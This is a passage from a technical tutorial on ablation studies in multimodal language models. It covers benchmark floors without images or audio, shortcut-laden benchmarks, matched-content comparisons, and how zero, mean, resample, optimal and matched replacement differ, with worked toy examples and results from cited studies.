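The hypothetical team described earlier, whose ablation lowered the score on 400 questions about pictures from 75% to 63%, can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the intact model answers 204 of the questions correctly without the pictures. The floor is then 51%, the margin is 24 points, and the 12-point drop is half the margin.

Now suppose that the intact model answers 264 questions correctly without the pictures. The floor is then 66% and the margin only 9 points, so the ablated model, which lost 12 points, has fallen 3 points below the floor. Losing all use of the pictures would explain only 9 of those 12 points, which suggests that the ablation also damaged some of the language and knowledge that the model uses to answer without them.

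The three-point gap is only 12 questions, though. Suppose that on 80 questions, either the ablated model with pictures or the intact model without them is right and the other is wrong. Chance alone would then give the gap a standard deviation of about 9 questions, so the team would need a longer benchmark to be sure that the model had fallen below the floor.

A drop within the margin doesn't prove that the model lost vision either. Any question that requires the image also requires language, so damage to language could have caused the same 12-point drop. The margin only sets an upper limit on the drop that losing the image could explain.

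The same holds when the floor is close to zero. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, used questions with open answers, which leave a model no options to choose among. Six models scored between 1% and 9% without the images, and the images added 16 to 45 points. But when the researchers kept the same 540 images and changed the questions, the score of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on ones that another model had written from the image alone. The pictures were identical, so those 27 points reflect the demands of the questions. (Margins on two benchmarks are not on a common scale, since chance levels and difficulty differ.)

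### Music questions that need little music

MuChoMusic is a benchmark of 1,187 multiple-choice questions about pieces of music. When researchers replaced the music with noise or silence in earlier experiments, the scores barely changed. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, measured two models' use of the recordings more directly. They masked words of the question and short stretches of the recording in many combinations, and noted how each combination changed the model's score for its original answer. Averaging over the combinations gives each word or stretch a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor adds to a joint result.

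Qwen-Audio answered 47% of the questions correctly, and the recording accounted for 21% of the total effect on its answers. The other model, MU-LLaMA, had only 32% correct, although the recording accounted for 47% of the effect. (These shares count effects in either direction, so a recording that pushes a model away from its answer also counts as used.)

Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found in *Are you really listening?* that language models with no audio input score up to 56.4% on this benchmark. That is higher than Qwen-Audio's score with the music on the part of the benchmark that Morais and Fuentes used. Morais and Fuentes attribute such high scores without audio to the wrong options. Two of the three are unrelated to the right answer, so a model that rules them out can get 50% by guessing between the remaining two options.

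If ablating some of Qwen-Audio's heads lowered its MuChoMusic score by ten points, those heads might have been processing the text of the answer options, but they might also have been processing the audio. In one example, the model correctly reported a bell, and the parts of the recording that most supported the word "bell" were those in which the bell rang. Morais and Fuentes saw the same pattern in the other questions about a single sound event, but they had only 13 such questions, mostly ones the models had answered correctly.

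Zang and colleagues also made a revised version of the benchmark, on which text-only models score close to chance. *Are you really listening?* reports that replacing the music with noise significantly lowered the scores of only two audio models on the original version, but pushed every audio model tested to near or below chance on the revised one. A drop on the revised version would be much better evidence about whether a model hears the music than a drop on the original.

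### How the missing input affects the floor

A model trained to answer questions about images has rarely been given such a question without an image. Removing the image therefore has side effects beyond the loss of visual information, and the model's score without the image depends on how the researcher removes it.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, left the images out. Four frontier models kept 70–80% of their scores on average, and models often described details of pictures they had never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found a related effect with images that lacked the evidence needed to answer a question. Eight open models declined to answer in only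 11.4% of cases when asked the question directly, but they identified 78.0% of these cases as unanswerable when asked whether the question could be answered.

A blank picture or a silent recording isn't neutral either. Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely, citing evidence that silence interferes with a model's output. Other studies substitute an ordinary input from another item, as *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) does with unrelated recordings. This gives the model a normal kind of input, but that input may point to a wrong answer and lower the score below what the model would get with no information from that modality.

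An ablated model still receives image tokens and a question that assumes there is a picture, so the closer comparison is probably a floor measured without telling the model that anything is missing. Measuring the floor in at least two ways is safer. A claim that an ablation lowered the score below the floor should hold for the lowest measured floor, and a claim that the drop fits within the margin above the floor should hold for the highest.

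The intact model can also do worse with an input than without it. In *Don't CLAP* (2026), Qwen2-Audio had to choose the caption that fitted a music recording. When the captions differed in timbre, it chose correctly 68.2% of the time with the captions alone and 63.9% with the recording as well.

Foo and colleagues sorted MMAU questions by whether models answered them correctly with and without the audio. On average, the eight models answered 39.5% of the questions correctly in both conditions, 29.1% only with the audio, and 5.1% only without it. The full score is therefore 39.5 + 29.1 = 68.6%, and the floor is 39.5 + 5.1 = 44.6%. The margin of 24.0 points equals the share of questions answered correctly only with the audio minus the share answered correctly only without it.

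Suppose an ablation garbles the audio without removing it. The model loses the 29.1% of questions that it needed the audio for, but the garbled sound still misleads it on the 5.1%. It then scores 39.5%, about five points below the 44.6% floor for a model without audio, even though its language ability is unharmed. A team can test for this by running the ablated model without any audio. If the score returns to 44.6%, the garbled input probably caused the extra drop. If it stays below, the ablation has damaged something that the model needs for text.

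### Filtered benchmarks and image-only shortcuts

A text-only model can sometimes answer even carefully written questions. *HumMusQA* (2026) reports that such a model correctly answered roughly half of the questions labelled as most difficult, although the question writers had tried to make all four options equally likely. Benchmark designers therefore often use a model to filter questions. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) describes an audio question answering contest whose organizers removed the questions that a text-only model could solve and had people check the rest, which left 3,000 items.

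Filtering a benchmark removes the questions that the filtering model can answer without the relevant modality, but later models can answer some of those that remain. VideoMME was filtered against the leading model of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gets 58.2% without the videos. MMMU-Pro leaves out the MMMU questions that text-only models could solve, but Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 858 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions (49.6%) without images.

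An ordinary test without images also misses patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark's own text. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes to find these patterns by training a model on the text of some test questions and checking whether it can then answer the others. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and it outperformed both frontier models and radiologists on unseen questions. The danger for an ablation study is greatest when the model under study has trained on similar questions, because its own floor will then be high. This is another reason to measure that floor directly.

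Filtering can also distort the remaining benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter keeps the questions on which guessing from the text gives the wrong answer, so the model's text-based expectations now lower its score.

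A benchmark without text shortcuts may have image shortcuts instead. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) tested 23 multiple-choice benchmarks in four conditions: with the correct image and question, with another item's image, with another item's question, and with both replaced. They took the majority vote of three models. On MMBench, the models beat the random baseline by 41% with the right image but the wrong question. In one of the paper's examples, a model identifies a symbiotic relationship from the picture although the question is about something else, because it only needs to choose the option that fits the picture.

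Image shortcuts also turned up in MMMU-Pro and MMStar, which had both been filtered for text shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove one kind of shortcut have introduced the other. In their data, such efforts coincide with the other kind of shortcut in many benchmarks, which is suggestive, but these benchmarks also differ in many other ways. He and Chen describe a case with a clear cause, in a benchmark on unanswerable questions. Its designers had made some of the questions by blanking out cells in pictures of tables, and a simple classifier could spot those pictures with over 99% accuracy without seeing the question.

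Image shortcuts do less harm to an ablation study than text shortcuts, since the model still has to use the image. But they change what a drop in score is evidence of. On MMBench, a component that matches the most prominent object to the answer options could account for much of the score. If ablating it caused a large drop, a team might wrongly conclude that the component finds whatever part of the image the question asks about.

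Only four of the 23 benchmarks clearly needed both the image and the question. One of them, POPE, has several yes-or-no questions about each image, some with the answer yes and others no. Neither the image nor the question is enough by itself to determine the answer.

### Matching the content

Even two benchmarks with large margins may differ in much more than the modality, as MINER's datasets did. Researchers can address this by matching content, which means presenting the same information in two modalities and keeping the question, answer and scoring the same.

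Kadir and Sonntag apply the idea within a single modality. They put four photographs in a grid and ask the model about one. They block a set of heads from attending either to the photograph with the answer or to another of the same size, and compare the probability of the correct answer in the two cases. Both versions restrict the same heads to the same degree, so general damage largely cancels out.

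The heads were chosen by their attention to relevant image regions. For the sets chosen by attention from the words of the question or the answer, hiding the relevant photograph lowered the probability by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another photograph did. For the sets chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt, the difference was at most 0.007. The heads in the first group evidently carry content from the relevant photograph. Only a comparison across modalities can show whether they would do the same for a sound.

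### The same number, spoken and shown

Wang, Li and colleagues made such a comparison in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (October 2026). Retrieval heads are a small group of attention heads that find relevant information in a long input and pass it to the output. Researchers had already found them in text and vision-language models. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether models that also process audio use the same heads for it.

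One test hides a six-digit number in a long video in one of two ways. In the audio version, a synthetic voice reads out the digits and the picture is unchanged. In the visual version, a banner shows the number for one second and the soundtrack is unchanged. The video, the number, its place in the video and the question ("What is the secret number?") are the same in both. A model given only the question would score practically zero, because it has almost no chance of guessing six digits.

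For each head $h$, the researchers measured how much attention it sent from the question to the tokens that contained the number. They subtracted the attention that it sent there when the question was uninformative:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_h^{(i)} - u_h^{(i,\varnothing)}\right)$$

Here $u_h^{(i)}$ is the attention in example $i$ with the real question, and $u_h^{(i,\varnothing)}$ is the attention with the uninformative question. The subtraction removes any fixed preference for certain positions, which would otherwise let a head score highly regardless of the question. The 5% of heads with the highest scores counted as retrieval heads.

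In each of eight models, between 69% and 83% of the retrieval heads for the spoken number were also retrieval heads for the number on screen. Two random selections would have shared fewer than three heads. The rankings of all heads were also similar, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92.

The researchers then set the retrieval heads' outputs to zero and tested the models on videos they had not used to select the heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads in each layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ablating the retrieval heads reduced accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to 0, while random ablation reduced it only to 96.9%. The retrieval heads were just as necessary for spoken numbers in the three other models tested, and ablating them also removed most of the models' ability to find numbers on screen.

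A smaller group of heads ranked among the top 20 for both versions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 14 of these shared heads, fewer than 2% of its total. Wang and colleagues ablated them on eight other benchmarks, and did the same with 14 heads that they had selected for finding natural images. Each set had its own random control. The table gives results for five of the benchmarks, and the last two columns show how many points the model lost beyond the loss under random ablation:

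| Benchmark | Intact score (%) | Shared heads | Image-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 72.5 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| CV-Bench (spatial perception) | 75.5 | 16.3 | 5.7 |
| MMStar (general image questions) | 67.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 83.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 52.5 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

Removing the shared heads had a statistically significant effect on four of the eight benchmarks. On MathVista, which involves no sound, removing heads that the model uses to find a spoken number lowered the score by 22.3 points more than removing random heads did.

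A team that ran only the audio test would have missed this. The score fell from 98.3% to 0, the random control barely changed it, selection and testing used separate data, and no model can pass the benchmark without the recording. By the standards discussed so far, that is an excellent result, and "audio heads" would have seemed the obvious name. But a large margin shows only that the task needs the recording. It does not show whether the ablated heads do anything specific to recordings, and here most of them do the same job for text on a screen. They may even have existed before the model was trained on audio. On text retrieval tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the head scores of models that process audio correlated strongly with those of the language or vision-language models they were built from.

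The head rankings agreed less when the researchers compared spoken digits with natural images instead of digits on a screen. Much of this difference came from changing what the model had to recognize. Without the matched comparison, the researchers might have made the opposite mistake and attributed the difference to modality.

Some heads in the study may serve only one modality. Between 17% and 31% of the retrieval heads for spoken numbers were not among those for numbers on screen, and ablating only those heads would test whether they matter only for sound. The spoken numbers and the digits on the banner are both language, so the overlap may be largest for information that a model can put into words. Comparing the heads for the sound of a cough with those for a picture of someone coughing would be a harder test of whether modalities share heads.

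## Choosing how to disable a component

Wang and colleagues disabled retrieval heads by setting their outputs to zero, as did most of the studies described so far. But a head in a trained model may never output zero on a real input, and later layers can respond to that zero as if it were a signal. Researchers can use several other values instead, and the choice can change a benchmark drop by tens of points.

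### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a component's output lowers performance. *Deletion* removes the information the output carried about this particular input. *Spoofing* introduces false information. The new value may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the rest of the model's activity and produce states that never occurred in training. Measuring how much the model relies on a component's information requires isolating the damage from deletion.

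A toy model shows the difference. It classifies photographs, half of them of cats and half of dogs. Component A outputs 8 for a cat and 12 for a dog. Component B should output −1 for a cat and +1 for a dog, but it is right on only 80% of the photographs. The last layer adds the two outputs and classifies the photograph as a dog if the sum is above 10. With both components intact, the model is always right, because A outweighs B.

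If ablating A only removed its information, the last layer could still follow B and be right 80% of the time, so deletion accounts for a 20-point drop. But if the researcher sets A to zero, the sum is always −1 or +1, so the layer answers "cat" every time and accuracy falls to 50%. Spoofing accounts for the other 30 points, because the zero acts as overwhelming evidence for a cat.

### Five replacement rules

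In the formulas below, $a(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, and $\tilde a(x)$ is the value that replaces it.

Zero ablation uses

$$\tilde a(x) = 0$$

and answers the question of what happens when the component is gone altogether. That is the right question for an engineer who wants to prune the model. Its typical failure is the one in the toy model, where zero is far from anything the component normally outputs. The risk is small for a neuron that is silent on most inputs, because zero is then its usual value.

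Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set $D$:

$$\tilde a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[a(x')]$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits a head's output into a steady part and a part that varies with the input, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the head's response to the input matters.

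When mean ablation fails, the reference set is usually the cause. If 90% of the reference photographs in the toy example show dogs, the mean is 11.6. The sum then always exceeds 10, and the model answers "dog" every time. In multimodal models, averaging across modalities can also mislead. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on image tokens and stays at 0 on text tokens, and the reference set has equal numbers of both. The overall mean is 3, so mean ablation sets the neuron to 3 during a text-only exam, when it would otherwise have stayed at 0. The text score may fall as a result, which would make the neuron look less specific to images than it is. Computing a separate mean for each modality avoids this.

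Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random:

$$\tilde a(x) = a(x'), \qquad x' \sim D$$

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, which tests whether it matters which input the output came from. The component does produce the substituted value, but that value carries information about the wrong input. In the toy model, A's output indicates the wrong animal half the time and overrides B's whenever it does, so accuracy is 50%, the same as under zero ablation but for a different reason.

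Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, uses the constant that does the least harm:

$$\tilde a(x) = a^*, \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x; a),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the intact model's output, $f(x; a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without any information from the component. Zero and the mean are constants, so they cannot do better than the best constant. Resampling uses a different value each time, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Any damage these three methods do beyond that of optimal ablation is therefore spoofing.

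The guarantee applies to the loss $\mathcal{L}$, not to benchmark accuracy. Researchers find the constant by training, usually starting from the mean, and the result can depend on how common each answer is in the training data. If 90% of the toy photographs showed dogs, the best constant would be one that made the model always answer "dog". The model would then be right on 90% of those photographs but only 50% of a balanced test.

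Matched replacement uses the output on a deliberately chosen partner $\pi(x)$, which differs from $x$ in one respect:

$$\tilde a(x) = a(\pi(x))$$

Transplanting a component's output from a partner input tests whether the component carries the one difference between the two inputs. If every cat photograph has a partner photograph of a dog in the same room and pose, A's output always indicates the wrong animal and the toy model gets every photograph wrong. This is strong evidence that A carries information about the kind of animal, but the 100-point drop greatly overstates how much the model needs A. The method's main weakness is that it leaves whatever the two inputs share unchanged, so it would miss anything A conveys about the room. The partners may also differ in more ways than the researcher intended, which is why Quirke's transplant from an addition prompt needed a control transplant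 from another subtraction prompt.

| Replacement for A | Value | Toy model's answers | Correct | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | always "cat" | 50% | 50 |
| Mean, balanced reference set | 10 | follow B | 80% | 20 |
| Resample | 8 or 12 at random | follow the random value | 50% | 50 |
| Optimal | any value between 9 and 11 | follow B | 80% | 20 |
| Matched, other animal | 12 for a cat, 8 for a dog | always wrong | 0% | 100 |

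Spoofing can be just as large in a real model. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a text model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For matched replacement, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The middle column below gives, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each of the other methods. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched replacement.

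| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from matched replacement, so a researcher who used it to find the most important heads would have picked a different set. These results come from one task in a small, old model, and spoofing's share of the damage will differ in other models and tasks.

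### When the choice changes the verdict

Park and colleagues studied text models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked whether attention heads that became active only after reasoning training mattered more than heads that had been active only in the original model. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they mean-ablated five heads of each kind and tested the model on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. Ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so neither group mattered more by this test.

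They switched to zero ablation for the main experiments, which used five to ten heads per group and had a slightly higher starting score, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the pilot. The groups now came apart:

| Heads set to zero | AMC | AIME 2025 (a harder competition) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning heads | 59.0 | 16.6 |
| Original-model heads | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| Heads selected on trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 |

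But the group that matters more differs between the two competitions. The last row is also odd because zeroing heads that the researchers had selected on trivia questions left the model unable to do mathematics. Those heads may produce a steady output that the model needs for any task. In the 7B version, zeroing the trivia heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40 to 50.

Park and colleagues give two reasons for choosing zero ablation. First, their prompts varied so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that they could not build a good reference set, which is a fair objection to mean ablation. Second, mean ablation did little to separate the groups. This reason is weaker, since the groups may really have been alike, and choosing an intervention because it separates them resembles choosing a selection rule because it gives the largest drop. Park and colleagues are suitably modest in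 their conclusion, treating a large drop under zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

In another study of text models, the choice between zeroing and mean ablation made little difference. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the five heads that Llama-3.1-8B most needs for mathematics. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. On a test of plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. The differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about 4 to 9 points. Scores on general language tests fell by 1.0 point under both methods.

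This agreement is stronger evidence because Bair and colleagues had found the heads by zeroing. If the original drop had come mostly from a reaction to zeros, it should have shrunk under mean ablation. It did not, likely because the model uses the information these heads carry about each problem. Two heads in this model account for most of the GSM8K drop, and earlier research had found that they tend to attend to the first and second number in a calculation. Zeroing and mean ablation both remove the information about which numbers those are.

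### Blanking out an image

In multimodal research, zeroing often serves to blank out a whole image. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, did this to reduce hallucinations, which here means statements about a picture that the picture does not support. Their method runs LLaVA-1.5 twice, once with the image features and once with the features set to zero, and penalizes words whose probability hardly depends on the image. They also tried three other ways of producing the version without an image, and scored the resulting answers on part of MMHal-Bench, where higher is better:

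| Replacement for the image features | Score |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.55 |
| A vector trained on 100 images to stand for "no image" | 3.48 |
| The same image's features in shuffled order | 3.22 |
| Random noise | 3.15 |

Zeroing and the trained vector gave similar results, which suggests that zeros are not an especially strange input at the point where the image enters the decoder. This evidence is indirect, because the scores measure how well the hallucination method works with each replacement, not how much each replacement lowers a benchmark score. Two replacements could disturb the model in different ways and still be equally useful for spotting unsupported words. The full benchmark also has only 96 questions and relies on a single language model as judge.

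*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) compares three ways of zeroing an image partway through the decoder in four models. The first sets the states of all image tokens to zero after one layer and lets later layers compute from there. The second zeroes them again after every later layer. The third zeroes them once, then stops later attention layers from attending to the image tokens. The researchers tested each method on 256 multiple-choice questions about images.

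| Model | Extra loss from zeroing once, compared with zeroing after every layer | Extra loss from zeroing once, compared with blocking attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.2 | 28.1 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Repeated zeroing did less harm than zeroing once in all four models, although one would expect it to do at least as much. Lost information cannot explain the gap, because both versions delete the same information. A token can draw only on tokens before it, and the question comes after the image, so the zeroed image tokens cannot recover what the picture showed. The extra 35-point drop from zeroing once in Qwen2.5-VL-3B must come from the states that later layers built from the zeros, which were probably unlike any that occurred in training. The researchers picked one layer per model to show contrasting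 patterns, so these figures show how large the confound can get but not its usual size.

They then repeated the comparison in three of the models with replacements other than zero: average states, noise, states from another image at half of the positions, and the same image's states in a different order. With these replacements, the drop from inserting the replacement once was never more than 0.8 points larger than the drop from inserting it after every layer. But in Chameleon-7B, inserting average states after every layer lowered the score by 15.2 points more than inserting them once.

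These experiments overwrite everything the model holds at the image positions. Zeroing one head removes only one of many terms in a sum, so the confound should usually be smaller. It grows with the number of components zeroed at once.

### Swapping states between paired images

The study's main experiments use matched replacement with pairs of photographs from the NaturalBench benchmark. Each pair shares a yes-or-no question whose answer differs between the two photographs. The measure $m$ is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". For a pair in which image A favours "Yes" and image B favours "No", the total effect of the image is $m(A) - m(B)$.

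The researchers want to know how much of this effect has already passed from the image tokens to the text tokens at each layer $k$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on image A up to layer $k$.
2. Replace the states of the image tokens with those that image B produces at the same layer, and leave the text tokens alone.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure $m$.
4. Repeat with A and B exchanged, and average the two results.

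After the swap, image A can influence the answer only through what the text tokens have already picked up. The amount transferred by layer $k$ is

$$C_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[m(B \leftarrow A)_k - m(B)\big] - \big[m(A \leftarrow B)_k - m(A)\big]\Big)$$

where $(B \leftarrow A)_k$ is the run that starts with A and receives B's image states at layer $k$.

Suppose $m(A) = 4$ and $m(B) = -6$, so the total effect is 10. Swapping B's image states into the run on A gives $m = 1$, which is 7 above $m(B)$. The reverse swap gives $m = -3$, which is 7 below $m(A)$. So $C_k = 7$, and 70% of the effect has reached the text tokens by this layer.

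Each layer's contribution is the increase since the layer before, $\Delta_k = C_k - C_{k-1}$. If $C$ was 2 one layer earlier, this layer contributed 5. Before the first layer nothing has passed to the text, so $C$ is 0. After the last layer a swap can no longer affect the answer, so $C$ equals the total effect. When the contributions are added up, all the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \Delta_k = C_{L-1} - C_{-1} = m(A) - m(B)$$

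In ordinary ablations of one layer at a time, the drops can add up to far more or far less than the total.

A few layers accounted for most of the transfer. In Qwen3.5-4B, layer 11 (counting from 0) contributed 49% of the effect and layer 15 another 22%. Two layers accounted for 83% in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and three for 72% in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The shares add up to the right total by construction, so the sum can't show that they are correct. They also depend on the order of the layers, because an effect that needs two layers counts entirely towards the later one. To check the result, the researchers inserted A's image states for a single layer only and then restored B's, which gave almost the same pattern across layers (correlations of 0.99 or higher). When they replaced the matched partners with photographs from unrelated items, layer 11 still contributed 47%, but layer 15 fell from 22% to about 13%,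 about the same as layer 10. Layer 11's lead is therefore well established, but the ranking of the other layers is less certain.

A continuous measure such as $m$ can also reveal damage that accuracy misses. When the researchers reduced the precision of Qwen3.5-0.8B's stored image states to 4 bits per number, the total effect of the image fell by a fifth with no detectable change in accuracy.

### Short answers and written-out reasoning

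If nearly all of the effect has passed to the text by some layer, the model should work without the image tokens after that layer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers predicted from the swaps that this point comes just before layer 16, then tested the prediction by deleting the image tokens. Deleting them just before layer 16 raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by 0.4 points, while deleting them one layer earlier lowered it by 3.1 points. Across six models, the prediction matched the earliest safe layer for deletion in four and was one layer late in the other two.

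The result did not hold for answers that the model has to work out in writing. Deleting the image tokens before layer 16 lowered accuracy on MMStar by 18.0 points in mathematics and 13.6 points in logical reasoning, but made no detectable difference in the benchmark's other four categories. Yet by the swap-based measure, only 1.3% of the image's effect on the mathematics questions remained at that layer.

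The explanation is that the swaps measure the effect on an answer given straight after the question, whereas a model that reasons in writing goes back to the image as it writes. The researchers separated two things that deletion does at once. It stops later layers from updating the image tokens, and it stops new words from attending to them. They tested the two on 100 mathematics questions per model:

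| Image tokens in the late layers | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76% | 72% |
| Deleted | 57% | 50% |
| Updated, but new words cannot attend to them | 57% | 55% |
| No longer updated, but new words can attend to them | 75% | 69% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the model could attend to the image while writing. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to compare two car fares in a table of ferry prices. With attention to the table, it found $7 and $5. With that attention blocked, it wrote $3 and $2, which are bicycle fares. With the image tokens deleted, it wrote $4 and $3.

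The wording of the prompt was enough to hide Qwen3-VL-4B's dependence on late attention to the image. On 300 MMStar questions, blocking that attention lowered the model's score by 8.3 points when it could reason in writing, but by only 1.0 point when the prompt told it to reply with just the letter of an option. A team that ablated late heads on a letter-only benchmark could wrongly conclude that those heads do nothing with images. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that late attention to video made no difference to accuracy, but their result would need the same check before anyone extended it to longer answers.

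### Matching the method to the claim

| Claim | Method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The model does worse with this component removed | Zero | Repeat with mean ablation |
| The component's response to the input matters on this benchmark | Mean | Use reference inputs of the same modality and prompt format |
| The component supplies information that the model cannot get elsewhere | Optimal | Fit the constant on separate items with the same mix of answers |
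| The component carries particular content from an image or recording | Matched replacement, in both directions | Add a control partner that shares the content |
| The same, where no matched pairs exist | Resample | Draw from the same modality and average over several draws |

To show that a component matters more for one modality than for another, a study must disable it the same way on both benchmarks and use benchmarks with answers of similar length. The study must also disable the randomly chosen control heads that way, since replacing their outputs with an average may reduce scores much less than replacing them with zeros.

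Running a second method usually takes little extra work, and a disagreement between the two is informative. If zeroing causes a large drop and mean ablation a small one, the model either needs the component's average output or is reacting to the zeros. Either way, the drop is not evidence about what the component conveys from the image. If matched replacement changes the answers but mean ablation does not, the component probably carries the content, and the model has another way to get it when the component doesn't supply it.

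## Why a small drop does not clear a component

If an ablation leaves the score unchanged, the model does not need the component for that benchmark under that intervention. But the component may still carry visual or auditory information that the intact model uses. The score may be unchanged because another component supplies the same information, because later layers compensate for the loss, or because the benchmark does not require the information.

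### Two heads and an OR rule

Suppose a model correctly names the main object in each of 400 pictures. Heads 1 and 2 each copy the object's identity from the image tokens to the end of the prompt, and the model answers correctly if at least one copy arrives. Head 3 does nothing. Without a picture, the model never names the right object.

| Heads ablated | Correct answers | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
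| None | 400 | – |
| 1 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 100 |

Ablated one at a time, the two heads that do all the work look exactly like the idle one. The difference shows up only in the interaction, which is the joint drop minus the separate drops:

$$I = D(\{1,2\}) - D(\{1\}) - D(\{2\}) = 100 - 0 - 0 = 100$$

If the heads' contributions were additive, $I$ would be zero. If the model needed both copies (an AND rule), ablating either head or both would lower the score by 100 points, so $I$ would be −100.

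Running the test in reverse also reveals the OR rule. If both heads start out ablated, restoring either one brings the score back to 400. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that restoring parts of a disabled model can identify every member of an OR group, while disabling parts of an intact model cannot. But restoring can miss members of an AND group, because bringing back only one of them has no effect.

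### Sixteen heads in a vision encoder

He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on the attention heads of a vision encoder in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*. They scored each head by how reliably its attention separated objects from background, from 0.5 for no preference to 1 for always favouring one over the other. They then mean-ablated the eight most specialized heads in the encoder's middle layers and, separately, the eight least specialized.

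Ablating the specialized heads lowered the average score on 23 tasks by 1.25 points, and ablating the unspecialized heads lowered it by 1.07. The difference was also small in two encoders with other attention designs. In one, ablating the specialized heads lowered the score by 0.20 points less than ablating the unspecialized ones, and in the other it lowered the score by 0.27 points more.

Ablating all sixteen heads together had much larger effects on three of the four benchmarks that He and colleagues list:

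| Benchmark | Intact score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 68.00 | 16.7 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 53.46 | 13.8 |
| V* (finding small details) | 48.69 | 13.1 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 29.11 | −0.1 |

They conclude that specialization matters collectively, while individual heads are interchangeable. The results do show that a one-point drop after removing eight heads does not justify calling the heads in those layers dispensable. The results are weaker evidence about specialization, because the encoder has sixteen heads per layer, so "all 16" apparently means every head in the middle layers. Removing that much attention would probably hurt performance whether or not the heads were specialized. The published figures also don't show how far the joint drop exceeded the sum of the two separate drops, because the separate drops are averages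 over 23 tasks and the joint drops are for single benchmarks.

The ablation made no difference on MMMU. He et al. attribute this to the benchmark's emphasis on reasoning, but the intact model's score of 29.1% was also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had almost no room to fall. A team that tested only on MMMU would have concluded that none of the sixteen heads mattered.

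### The Hydra effect

Heads 1 and 2 in the invented example both contribute in the intact model. In self-repair, by contrast, ablating one component changes what later components contribute. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter text model in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one layer at a time.

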